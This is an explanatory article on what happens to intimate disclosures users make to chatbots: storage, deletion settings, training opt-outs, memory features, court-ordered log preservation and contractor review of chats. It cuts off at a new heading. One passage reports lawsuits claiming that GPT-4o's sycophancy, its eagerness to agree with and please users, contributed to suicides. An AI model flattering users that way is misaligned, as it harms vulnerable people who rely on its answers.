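# What happens to intimate user disclosures in AI training and safety pipelines

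## What people tell chatbots, and what they expect to happen to it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of text. People use chatbots for homework, code and recipes, and they also tell them about illness, sex, grief, debt and suicidal thoughts. An intimate disclosure is something a user tells a chatbot about health, sex, relationships, abuse, money or distress that the user would not tell most people. The company that runs the chatbot receives every message. Depending on the account, the settings, the country and the wording, the company may keep the message for years, scan it for signs of danger, let an employee or contractor read it, or train a later model on it.

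Suppose that a woman called Joanne types this into a free chatbot late one evening:

> I've been having panic attacks since February, mostly in the car outside work. My doctor put me on sertraline 50mg and I haven't told Darren because we're arguing about the kids and he'd use it. I'm the only music teacher at a small school so everyone would know if I went off sick. Some nights I think they'd all be better off without me. Is it normal to feel worse the first two weeks?

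Joanne asks whether an antidepressant can make people feel worse at first. She also mentions a drug and its dose, her husband's first name, a quarrel about the children, and a job that only one person at her school holds, and she writes a sentence that may refer to suicide. Her name isn't in the text, but the company has the email address she signed up with.

When a user presses send, the app sends the message to the company's servers, because the strongest models are too large to run on a phone. The model computes a reply there from the message and the earlier conversation. The company saves both sides of the exchange under the user's account, which is why she can reopen the chat on a laptop the next day. Her message doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, unless the company later uses it in training.

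### How a message can enter a model

Companies train chatbots in stages, and user text can enter at each of them. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most text, largely web pages and books, which developers split into short pieces called tokens. At every position, the model gives a probability to each possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole collection.

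Companies can pretrain models without private chats, though they could add them. Chats can also enter pretraining data through the public web. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini let users create a link to a conversation, and search engines and web archives picked up many of these links. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 such conversations in August 2025 for *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). Anyone who gathers web text for pretraining could collect the same pages.

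A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the company fine-tunes it by training it further on example conversations in which a good reply follows each user message. Staff can invent the examples, or the company can pair real messages with replies written by a person or a model. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers commonly count only the tokens of the reply. Joanne's message would then serve as context, and her details would be counted only where the reply repeats them, for instance in a phrase like "the panic attacks you've had since February".

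In training on ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two replies to the same message, or users press a thumbs-up button. The company uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives a score r(x, a) to an answer a to a message x. The usual method minimises −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where a is the reply that people preferred, b is the one they rejected, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The company then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. Joanne's text is the x in that formula, and the method needs it because nobody can judge an answer without the question. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) names RLHF and fine-tuning as the ways companies keep updating their models on what users write.

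How much of this a company may do depends largely on who its customer is. Joanne uses a consumer service, and the company decides what to do with her messages within standard terms that it wrote. EU law calls such a company the controller and puts the main duties on it. A hospital or bank that buys chatbot access for its staff signs a contract, which ordinarily requires the provider to process messages on the customer's instructions and rules out training on them unless the customer agrees. The hospital also has lawyers and its own duties to patients, whereas Joanne has to rely on a settings page. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) states that ChatGPT trains on user content by default and that users struggle to find the setting that stops it.

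How a message is handled depends on the user's account, not on the message's content. If Joanne pasted the same message into a chatbot that her school provides, the school's contract would govern it, and the school might be able to read it. If she typed it into a wellness app that runs on another company's model, the app maker's terms would apply, along with a contract between the two companies that she has never seen.

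### How much people disclose

In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Advice could mean help with exam technique or with a violent boyfriend, so the 68% does not measure intimate use. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that younger children also turn to chatbots when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

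Adults report less. One in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026. Among adults under 30 the share is one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Both shares include people who never use chatbots. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) and got much higher figures: 47% had discussed health or wellness, 35% had discussed personal finances, 27% had sought mental health support and 21% had discussed personal relationships. Only 6% reported discussing sexual or erotic topics, which is lower than studies of actual chats would suggest.

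People may not remember, or may not report, what they typed to a chatbot. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which individual users said they rarely shared information about their health, lifestyle or beliefs. But researchers who read users' chats find a good deal of this information.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al.), an early study of what people tell chatbots, sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million exchanges with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat's makers gave people free access to the models in return for permission to publish the chats. A commercial detector of personal identifiers flagged something in more than 70% of queries. That figure overstates real disclosure, because most of the flags were names of people and organisations, many users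 wanted stories written, and the detector cannot tell a character's name from a neighbour's. The paper's separate count of sensitive topics is more informative. GPT-4 labelled almost 15% of queries as touching on matters such as sexual preferences or drug use, which are not identifiers. Software that looks for names would flag "Darren" in Joanne's message but miss the panic attacks and the sertraline.

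WildChat's users are also unusual. It required no account, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some people used it to write erotica, or to try to get round the model's rules, without risking a ban from OpenAI.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, had a sample closer to everyday use. The two Rutgers researchers worked with histories that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated, each one the full export of an account up to February 2026. After they dropped people who had hardly used the service, 1,057 users and 179,057 conversations remained. A language model running offline read the users' side of every conversation, sorted any health information into seven categories and scored the privacy risk from 1 to 5. Personal health information turned up in 21.31% of conversations. The two highest risk scores, which cover things like a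 named clinic or details that could identify the patient, went to 3.62%. That is a share of all the conversations, 6,532 of them, and comes to about 17% of those with health information. (The published counts overshoot the total by 337 conversations, too few to matter.)

In about two-fifths of the 21%, people mention their age, sex or job to put a health question in context. Another quarter concerns diet, exercise and sleep. Stigmatised conditions (mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use) make up 8.13% of the health conversations. That is roughly 3,100 conversations, or 1.7% of all the participants' conversations with ChatGPT, and an average of about three per participant. The model filed each conversation under only one category, so some others about these conditions are probably counted elsewhere.

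Zaman and Hoque checked 200 of the model's labels by hand and found 94% correct. These labels came from the health categories, so the check provides little information about disclosures the model missed. The model also could not handle Hausa or other Nigerian languages. Two-thirds of the participants were men, and more than three-quarters were under 35. All were willing to give researchers their entire chat history, and people with the most to hide presumably declined.

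Mollaeefar and colleagues found a lower rate in conversations that users had shared by link. Of the 100,342 they analysed, 8% exposed private data, mostly identifiers and locations, and health made up only 3% of those cases. The rate is low partly because people who make a link usually mean someone else to read the chat, and partly because the researchers left out religion, political opinion and sexual orientation, which an automated check cannot judge reliably. Long conversations carried private data 2.5 times as often as short ones, and in the longer ones 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. The researchers suggest that users become less cautious as they go on, but the details may also come last because a task needs them last, as when someone finishes a letter by adding the address.

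### What users expect

Interviews offer some evidence that people become less cautious with chatbots over time. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom also kept a diary for four weeks. Most had started with work or school tasks and moved on to personal matters without noticing. They told the chatbot things they would not tell another person, because it felt private and free of judgment.

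The feeling has no legal backing. A chatbot company does not take on a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality merely because somebody confides in its product. Vecchione and colleagues point out that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, does not cover these chats, that courts can subpoena them, and that terms of service can let companies share them and train on them.

Many users, though, doubt that their chats are confidential and use chatbots anyway. Tran and colleagues asked their 300 respondents whether their chats would stay private, and the average answer was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Of the same people, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave to email. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 71% of Americans expect AI to make personal data less secure. Some of Vecchione and colleagues'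 participants had stopped therapy because they could not afford it. One assumed that the company would use her data regardless and concluded, "let me use it for my advantage".

Users do misunderstand how their chats are handled. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on mistaken ideas about how a company processes and keeps their chats, and *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* adds that many may not know that chats can be used for training or that they can opt out. Zaman and Hoque found the same gap in understanding with ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries facts from one chat into later ones and had saved health details that users never asked it to keep.

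The evidence is mixed on whether better information would change much. Nezhad and colleagues had ten computer science students complete office-type tasks in a copy of the ChatGPT interface, without telling them that the study was about privacy. The students showed little concern until a panel appeared that flagged names, addresses and similar details before sending. They then began to remove details, and some used the training opt-out that the panel offered. But the details were part of the exercise, not the students' own, and nobody was in distress. Vecchione and colleagues argue that their participants already knew the risks and lacked alternatives, which a warning would not give them. The second account seems closer to the truth for someone like Joanne. A panel could get her to delete "Darren", but she has to mention the panic attacks and the sertraline because she is asking about them.

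The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can help explain what would be wrong with a given use of Joanne's message. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows by the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, not on secrecy as such. Five things describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions on which it passes, which the theory calls the transmission principle. When Joanne tells her doctor about the panic attacks in confidence, the flow is proper. If the doctor tells her headteacher, the information is the same, but the new recipient and conditions break the norm. With the chatbot, each later step, such as sending the message to a contractor who rates replies or adding it to a training set, is a new flow with a new recipient. Darren is one of the people the information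 is about, though he sent nothing.

Chatbot conversations have no settled norms, so it is hard to say when a norm has been broken. A chat resembles a consultation, a diary and a web search, and people expect different things of each. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that their data cannot show whether users thought they were addressing the tool, the model, the company or the researchers collecting the chats.

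Tran and colleagues tested the theory. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying the sharing was. The researchers varied the recipient, its country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented or at least knew, and whether anyone had anonymised the chats and removed personal details. The recipient had no detectable effect, although the theory suggests it should and the researchers expected it to. Respondents rated sharing with a hospital no better than sharing with an insurance company or a big technology firm. Only consent or notice, anonymisation and the removal of personal details affected the ratings, and the effects were small. Sharing without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100.

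People may care about procedure and not about who ends up with their words. But the low ratings throughout suggest that respondents may have disliked the whole idea, leaving little room to rate some versions lower than others. Even a hospital that had asked in advance and received anonymised chats with the personal details removed scored only about 41 for appropriateness, below the neutral midpoint. Respondents rated training future AI models no differently as a purpose from fighting terrorism or personalising advertisements.

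## What is stored, for how long, and what the settings control

When Joanne sends a message, the company records much more than her words. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) lists the message and the reply, any files or voice recordings, account and device details, facts about the user stored by a memory feature, and the results of automated safety checks. Joanne can see and delete some of these records in the app, but she will probably never see others.

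She has most control over the conversation itself, which she can reopen or delete from her chat history. But if she had attached a photo of her prescription, ChatGPT might have saved a copy in Library, a separate file store. Deleting the chat would not delete that copy, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* as of November 2026.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, the Gemini record also includes her device's identifiers and settings, logs of how she uses the app, her general location, the model's intermediate reasoning steps and any summaries that Google generates from her chats. Before Google stores a location with a chat, it widens the location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. This makes it hard to find Joanne's house from the location record, but gives her little protection when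 her message mentions the only music teacher at a small school. Google keeps some usage data, such as how often she uses Gemini, until she deletes her whole Google account.

Safety scores are the least visible part of what companies store. Companies run conversations through classifiers, which are models that assign a text to a category such as "possible suicide risk", usually with a score. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years and the scores for seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (July 2026). The scores are numbers and contain none of the user's words, but they record that a conversation was flagged. Christakis explains that they let the company check whether a classifier is flagging chats more or less often over time. Users typically cannot find out whether a company has selected one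 of their chats for review.

### How the companies' rules compare

Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared the policies, help pages and settings screens of five consumer chatbots, collected between 1 and 23 February 2026. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, assessed the privacy policies six US developers had in place in May 2025, mainly against California's privacy law. They found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default and that some kept chats indefinitely. Both studies relied on documents, so they show what the companies allow themselves to do but not what happens on the servers.

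In the table below, the entries for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude come mainly from the companies' own pages from July to November 2026, and those for Grok and DeepSeek date from February. Meta AI has only one entry. Meta builds it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and Facebook, so what happens to a chat depends partly on those apps' rules. Christakis left Meta AI out for that reason.

| Service | Trains on chats by default? | Saved chats and deletion | Temporary chat | Flagged or reviewed chats | Source and date |
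|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Stay until the user deletes them; erasure follows within 30 days, with exceptions | No training; OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days | No separate period disclosed | OpenAI, November 2026; default and last entry from Christakis, February 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Google deletes them after 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No training; 72 hours | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat | Google, October 2026 |
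| Claude | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Stay until the user deletes them; erasure follows within 30 days | No training; absent from history | Text 2 years, scores 7 years | Anthropic, July 2026; default discussed below |
| Grok | Yes | Erasure within 30 days of deletion | No training; about 30 days, with exceptions | No separate period disclosed | Christakis, February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits training; setting not clearly described | Not clearly described | None described | No clear period | Christakis, February 2026 |
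| Meta AI | Yes | – | – | – | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

OpenAI can keep a deleted chat beyond the promised 30 days for security or legal reasons. The promise also doesn't cover a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identification means removing names and other identifiers, but the person may still be recognisable.

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic uses Claude chats for training by default. Christakis lists training as on by default. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change Anthropic announced in August 2025 as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic presents the setting as permission that the user gives. In its *Is my data used for model training?* (August 2026), the first condition for using a chat is that "you choose to allow us" to do so.

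Claude's training setting is an opt-out, though a more visible one than ChatGPT's, which users have to look for under "Data controls". According to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users choose a preference when they sign up, and existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. But Anthropic's Consumer Terms, as archived by ConductAtlas, allow training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings", so someone who accepts the screen without touching the switch has allowed it.

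### Settings that do less than they seem to

Suppose Joanne has turned training off, then gets a bad answer about sertraline and clicks thumbs-down. Christakis found that this click lets OpenAI and xAI, the maker of Grok, train on the entire conversation despite the opt-out. X, the social network that hosts one version of Grok, put the warning on a help page rather than beside the training setting.

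Christakis counted "at least two" companies with this rule, and the current pages of two others describe something similar. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity, and may train on it. If a user sends feedback to Google with "Keep activity" off, Google also collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploads, and trained staff review the material. On Google's wording, if Joanne asked about panic attacks in the evening and sent feedback about a pancake recipe the next morning, Google would collect both chats.

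The companies need the conversation to interpret a rating, but they also treat a click meaning "this answer was bad" as permission to reuse everything that led up to it. Christakis recommends that companies stop letting feedback override an opt-out, or at least show a notice that users cannot miss.

At Anthropic the training choice also affects retention. The company announced in 2025 that it would keep chats for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if not. In Anthropic's July 2026 wording, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, so refusing training does not by itself make chats disappear after a month. The five years apply to de-identified data in its training systems. Anthropic says the longer period helps it develop models and improve safety. If Joanne deletes the chat, Anthropic promises not to use it in later training, and Christakis understands the deletion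 to end the five-year period as well. He still objects that one setting controls both training and retention when a user may notice only one of them.

Google's "Keep activity" setting saves Gemini chats so that the user can return to them, and it also lets Google train on them. Joanne can't keep the conversation to reread in two weeks, when she expects the side effects to ease, without also making it available for training. Turning the setting off also disconnects some linked apps. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users turn off training and keep their history, which Christakis treats as the benchmark. So Gemini's link between history and training is a design choice, not a technical necessity.

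X revised its terms in January 2026 so that "Content" includes what people type to Grok and what it answers, and users license that content to X "for any purpose", including training. According to Christakis, this appears to undercut the opt-out in the privacy settings. He does not report how X reconciles the two, and users have no way to tell which prevails.

None of these switches stops every use. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* (August 2026) says the company may still train its safety models on flagged conversations after an opt-out. Google's staff may read chats for safety even with "Keep activity" off, and Google says its Gemini settings do not control whether it turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services. An opt-out also does not remove anything from a finished model. Anthropic will leave a user's stored chats out of future training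 runs, but not out of runs that have already started.

### What the memory feature keeps

The facts a chatbot remembers between chats are kept in a separate record with its own controls. OpenAI puts the memory settings under "Personalization", apart from the training switch, so Joanne could turn off training and still find her panic attacks mentioned in her profile.

The best evidence on how saved memories arise comes from the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Hoque analysed. More than 95% of the memories followed a message in which the researchers found no request to remember something. The export files contain each saved memory and the user's message just before it. The researchers searched those messages for requests such as "remember this" or "save to memory" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. To allow for typing errors, they accepted any phrase at least 80% similar, a threshold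 they set after checking 200 messages by hand.

Keyword matching misses requests that don't use the usual words, such as "From now on, assume I'm vegetarian," so the true share of automatic entries is probably somewhat lower. Even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, about 85% of entries would still be automatic. Zaman and Hoque also describe these entries as saved without consent, which is harder to establish from messages alone because some people presumably knew the feature was on and liked it. There is better support for the complaint that OpenAI's documentation presented the older memory feature as something the user directed, when it mostly ran by itself.

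The audit also found that memory changes what people said, tending to turn a passing symptom into a lasting diagnosis. Joanne wrote that she had been having panic attacks since February and had just started sertraline. An entry might read "has panic disorder, takes sertraline", with no date and no sign that she was asking a question. Months later, the chatbot could bring it up while she plans a holiday with Darren beside her. Someone at home is most likely to learn her secret this way, and opting out of training would not prevent that.

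OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", a background process that draws on many conversations to keep a user's memory up to date. Zaman and Hoque's 95% figure doesn't cover it, because they examined the older feature's separate entries in histories that end in February 2026. Since dreaming runs in the background, it seems unlikely to rely more on explicit requests than the older feature did.

Google lets eligible users view, edit and delete a summary of what Gemini remembers, and warns that Gemini may draw on sensitive information from their chats. Users have to delete a past chat to stop Gemini using it. Companies can also use memory to personalise advertisements. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in the United States. Christakis found that ad personalisation was on by default and, where memory was also on, drew on past chats and stored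 memories. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats for advertisements, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (July 2026) describes Claude as ad-free.

### Whether an opt-out is consent

In EU law, consent takes a clear action by a person who knows what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count, so leaving a training switch on is not consent, and Google doesn't claim that it is. For users in the EU and UK, Google bases model improvement on "legitimate interests", a separate legal ground that requires no agreement but has to be weighed against the user's own interests. Whether that ground is acceptable here is for regulators to decide. Google asks for Joanne's consent before it uses Memory to personalise her answers, but not before it uses her message to improve the service for everyone else.

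Staying with the default could plausibly count as tacit agreement if users knew about it, could change it easily, lost nothing by doing so, and mostly wanted what it gave them. The evidence for the first two conditions is poor. King and colleagues found that OpenAI alone had at least six separate policies governing chat data, and that some of the six developers they studied offered no opt-out. Four of the six appeared to include children's chats in training. Users lose nothing by opting out in ChatGPT, but they do in Gemini.

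The argument is weakest on what users want. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of chatbot data for training. People are stricter in surveys than in practice, so fewer may object when they use a chatbot. But if most people who think about it say no, and many users still leave the switch on, those users probably haven't thought about it.

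The companies argue that everyone gains from better models. Anthropic told users that their chats would help it detect harmful content more accurately, flag fewer harmless conversations, and improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. Google's reasons include safety and accuracy. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an appeal to guilt, according to Christakis. King and colleagues add that there is also a commercial reason, because developers have already collected most of the English text on the public web and need new sources.

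These reasons for wanting the data would apply equally to an opt-in. An opt-out yields more data because it includes everyone who never looks at the setting. A company could reply that volunteers would be few and unrepresentative, so the model would learn little from people like Joanne. That reply has some force for safety systems, which need examples of real distress, but less for general skills, since until 2025 Anthropic developed Claude without training on consumer chats unless users sent feedback. The companies also weaken their case by typically leaving out business customers' data unless those customers agree, even though they would benefit from better models too.

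Joanne's choice also can't settle the matter for Darren. If consent were the test, hers would cover at most what she wrote about herself. She has told the company, without his knowledge, that their marriage is in trouble, and if he has an account, his own switch doesn't govern her chats. Google tells users to get permission before recording other people in a live voice chat, but nobody could expect Joanne to ask Darren before writing about him. EU privacy law gives people like him rights, Google provides a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and Anthropic has a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy". To use any of these, Darren would have to suspect that he was in somebody else's conversation.

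### When a court overrides deletion

A court can require a company to keep chats that it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, in the *New York Times*'s ongoing copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, New York magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. For several months, when consumers deleted a chat, it disappeared from their account but not from OpenAI's systems. The order did not change who could opt out of training, as OpenAI told users at the time. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after late September 2025, and it moved the material it had already saved into a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

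According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations and later for 20 million, which OpenAI had drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI argued that nearly all users in the sample had no connection with the case. It offered to search the sample for chats that might contain *Times* text and to supply statistics on how people had used ChatGPT, but says the newspaper refused both.

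The *Times* and the other news publishers in the case wanted the logs to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles and to answer OpenAI's charge that they had manipulated the chatbot into producing the examples in their complaint. A search for copied passages would have missed chats in which the model paraphrased an article, or answered so fully that the user didn't need to read it. On privacy, they pointed out that OpenAI would remove identifying details first and that a court order barred the publishers from making the chats public. They also noted that another AI company had agreed to hand over 5 million chats in a separate case.

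Wang sided with the publishers in November 2025, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision in January 2026. The order gave the publishers' lawyers and their technical consultants access to all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

OpenAI made its statement as a litigant and had reasons besides privacy to keep the logs from its opponents, but its objection is still serious. Scrubbing a chat like Joanne's would remove "Darren" and perhaps the name of the drug. The chat would still describe a music teacher at a small school who sometimes thinks her family would be better off without her. Few people could identify her from that, but a lawyer or consultant who lived in the same town might. The publishers' safeguards mainly limit how far the chats can spread, and they gave no say to the users who wrote the 20 million conversations.

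The sample could reach back to 2022 because OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. If a user had deleted a conversation well before May 2025, OpenAI would ordinarily have had no copy left to preserve. The sample did not include business accounts.

### What becomes of Joanne's message

Say Joanne sends her message on 1 December 2026 and the companies' current rules stay as they are.

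If she deletes the chat the next morning, ChatGPT removes it from her history immediately, and OpenAI should erase it by 1 January 2027 unless it has a security or legal reason to keep it. Claude follows the same timetable, but if Anthropic's classifiers had flagged the message, the text could remain until December 2028 and the classifier scores until December 2033. A remark about her own despair doesn't obviously breach a usage policy, but the longer retention depends on whether the classifiers flag it, and she would probably not find out if they did. Deleting a Gemini chat doesn't delete a copy that Google has already sent for review, which Google can keep for up to three years without her account details.

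Suppose instead that she leaves the chat where it is and turns off training. Claude's setting covers chats that Anthropic already holds, so her message should stay out of any training run that starts later. Google's setting, as worded, covers only future chats, so she would also have to delete the earlier conversation. On all three services, anyone who gets into her account can still read the message if the chat is there.

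A temporary chat gives the most protection, but she has to choose it before she writes. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, and neither trains on them. OpenAI says a temporary chat in ChatGPT can draw on existing memories unless she turns personalisation off at the start. She also can't reopen the answer a fortnight later to check what it said about the first two weeks. If she saves the ChatGPT chat, it becomes an ordinary one and OpenAI applies her usual training setting to it.

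Finally, she might click thumbs-down because the answer was cold or wrong. OpenAI may then train on the conversation even if she has turned training off. Anthropic may keep it until December 2031 and train on it too, after separating it from her email address, though the text would still mention Darren, the children and the school.

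## Who reads conversations to judge answer quality

If Joanne leaves the training setting on, a stranger may read her message to grade the chatbot's reply. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all have people review real chats to improve their models. The fullest public account of this work is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on a leak. It describes instruction guides, Slack channels, a rating system and real users' messages from an OpenAI programme that employs hundreds of contractors. OpenAI reads chats for signs of danger in a separate operation.

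### Why companies use people, and real messages

A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but it is much harder to check whether a reply to Joanne is kind without gushing, or whether it deals properly with her remark about her family being better off without her. A model trained only on users' thumbs-up clicks may learn to flatter, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Reviewers with a written standard can mark a reply down even if the user enjoyed it. One aim of Project Lily is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less eager to agree and please. Several lawsuits claim that this trait in OpenAI's GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides.

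This explains why companies use human judges, but not why the judges need real messages. Companies also pay people to invent messages. For another OpenAI project, Project Stagecraft, 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at the startup Handshake AI each make up a person with a job and write requests that person might send a colleague, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. Invented requests don't expose anyone, and they suit professional tasks that the freelancer knows well. But someone paid to invent a distressed message would probably write a tidier one than Joanne's, making the suicidal thought obvious and leaving out the question about side effects that followed it. That is a fair argument for including some real messages, but it doesn't settle how many a company needs or how much else the judges should see about the people who wrote them.

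### How a rating works in Project Lily

How OpenAI chooses the conversations is unclear. A company can draw them at random or take more from areas where its chatbot does badly, and the choice affects how many intimate messages reviewers see. A batch chosen to improve emotional support would consist almost entirely of such messages.

As a rough estimate, if 500 reviewers each rated 25 conversations a day, five days a week, for 48 weeks, they would read 3 million conversations a year. Cox puts ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million, so if every conversation came from a different user and all users were equally likely to be picked, reviewers would read a chat from about one user in 300 each year. Only the number of users is a published figure, and the rest are guesses. On these guesses, the chance that reviewers would read one of Joanne's chats is small. But Zaman and Hoque found personal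 health information in about 21% of the conversations they analysed, and at that rate reviewers would read some 630,000 conversations a year containing health details.

Before a conversation reaches a contractor, OpenAI runs it through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that looks for and removes personal information. The company says the model can make mistakes. Contractors pick tasks from a dashboard that shows the user's prompt, and sometimes the whole conversation, but not the username.

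Reviewers sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they live. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds hobbies and other background to the list. Reviewers plausibly need the summary to judge some replies. If ChatGPT drew on Joanne's memories, a reviewer who couldn't see them would not know whether a remark about her children was thoughtful or made up. But the summary also lets a stranger rating one chat learn things she said in others.

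The reviewer reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes a form with four replies to each prompt. The reviewer marks at least three passages in each reply and explains why they work or fail, so one message yields at least twelve comments. The reviewer then scores each reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly needs improving).

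For Joanne's message, the summary might read, "Asks if sertraline can make anxiety worse at first. Mentions family conflict, possible suicidal thoughts." A reply that said "I know what that's like" would lose marks because OpenAI's guidelines forbid the chatbot to claim human experience. Too many emojis would also count against it. According to Tech Times UK, reviewers don't grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, so the person who reads her medical question would mostly be judging the style of the answer. The reviewer would need to know about her panic attacks to judge whether the reply is "appropriately warm", as OpenAI wants, but would hardly need to know her sertraline dose.

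OpenAI instructs reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information or "potential safety concerns", and Joanne's message contains both. It is unclear what happens after that. The reviewer doesn't have her username and can't contact her, and she may have written the message days or weeks earlier. Quality review is therefore a poor way to notice that someone is in danger, though reviewers will sometimes be the first people to read about it.

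One use of the scores is to train the reward model. Suppose the four replies score 6, 4, 4 and 2. They form six pairs, five of which have a winner because two replies tie. Each of those five pairs can go into the reward model's loss function, −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where r is the reward model's score, x is the message, a is the better reply and b is the worse one. If the reward model currently scores the worst reply one point above the best, the loss for that pair is −log σ(−1), or about 1.31. If training reverses the gap, the loss falls to about 0.31. Over many messages, this training brings the reward model closer to the reviewers' preferences.

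The other purpose is evaluation. OpenAI could have an old and a new version of ChatGPT answer the same thousand messages and compare their average scores. Joanne's message would then not change any model's parameters, so there would be no risk of a model repeating it, but a person would still have read it. Cox describes the contractors as training ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI uses at least some of the scores for training.

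Whatever its purpose, the review creates new records, including a stranger's summary of her message. Deleting the chat may not delete those records, because a reviewer's copy plausibly falls under OpenAI's exception for de-identified chats.

### Why a story without a username can still identify someone

Removing the username stops a reviewer from looking Joanne up in OpenAI's systems, but the details of her story remain, and they quickly narrow down who she could be. If the memories summary placed her in a county with 300 small schools, each with one music teacher, there would be 300 candidates. Even if all 300 had husbands, and one husband in 200 was called Darren, only one or two of them would be married to a Darren. These numbers are invented, but combining details that aren't unique on their own is a standard way to re-identify people.

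The filter would probably catch "Darren", leaving a curious stranger with 300 candidates again. It is less likely to catch "the only music teacher at a small school", which contains no name, number or address. In a description that Cox quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references".

To identify Joanne, a stranger would also need staff lists and some patience, and most reviewers have neither the time nor the wish to look. But a reviewer with a child at her school might recognize her from the job, the quarrel and the sick leave she is afraid to take, and would then learn about the sertraline without having tried to find out anything. With hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of millions of users, this is very unlikely to happen to Joanne in particular, but over millions of conversations it becomes much more likely to happen to somebody.

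OpenAI could also remove the job, the husband and the children from her message, which would leave a common question about a common drug that nobody could trace to her. But the details that identify her are largely the ones that make the reply hard to get right. Without them, a reviewer could not tell whether a reply took account of her fear that people at school would find out, or carelessly suggested that she talk to her husband.

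### Meta's contractors

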